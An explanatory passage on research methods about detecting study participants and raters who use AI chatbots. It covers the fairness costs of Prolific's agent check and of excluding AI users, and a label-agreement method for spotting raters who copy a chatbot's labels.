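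These errors may affect some groups more than others. Prolific warns that its check for agents may wrongly flag people who use assistive technology, and advises against using the check in studies that require such technology. An evaluation of how well a chatbot serves blind users could lose blind participants if it used the check.

Excluding participants who did use AI can also change the makeup of the sample. An article from Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a survey in which men, Black participants, Republicans, graduates and people newer to Prolific were more likely to say that they had used AI to help write answers. In the donated histories, people who used ChatGPT more in daily life were also more likely to use it in studies. Removing everyone who answered with AI help therefore leaves too few frequent users in a study about them.

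Zhang, Pang and colleagues propose a way to find raters who copy their labels from a chatbot when there is no text to examine. The researcher has a chatbot label the same items, then compares raters only on items to which it gave the same label. Suppose it labels 100 conversations safe. People who judge for themselves will call some of these unsafe, and they tend to pick the same ones, so their labels match more often on the same conversation than on two different ones. A rater who copies the chatbot calls all 100 safe, so their labels match other people's no more often on the same conversation than on different ones.

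In simulations, this method identified careless copying more robustly than the alternatives, but its theory assumes that all raters are alike. In the DICES safety ratings, Black and white raters differed sharply on some conversations. A careful rater from a small group whose opinions differ from everyone else's could score as badly as someone who never read the conversation. Researchers who use such a score can limit this harm by checking which groups the removed raters belong to and reporting the result with and without those raters.
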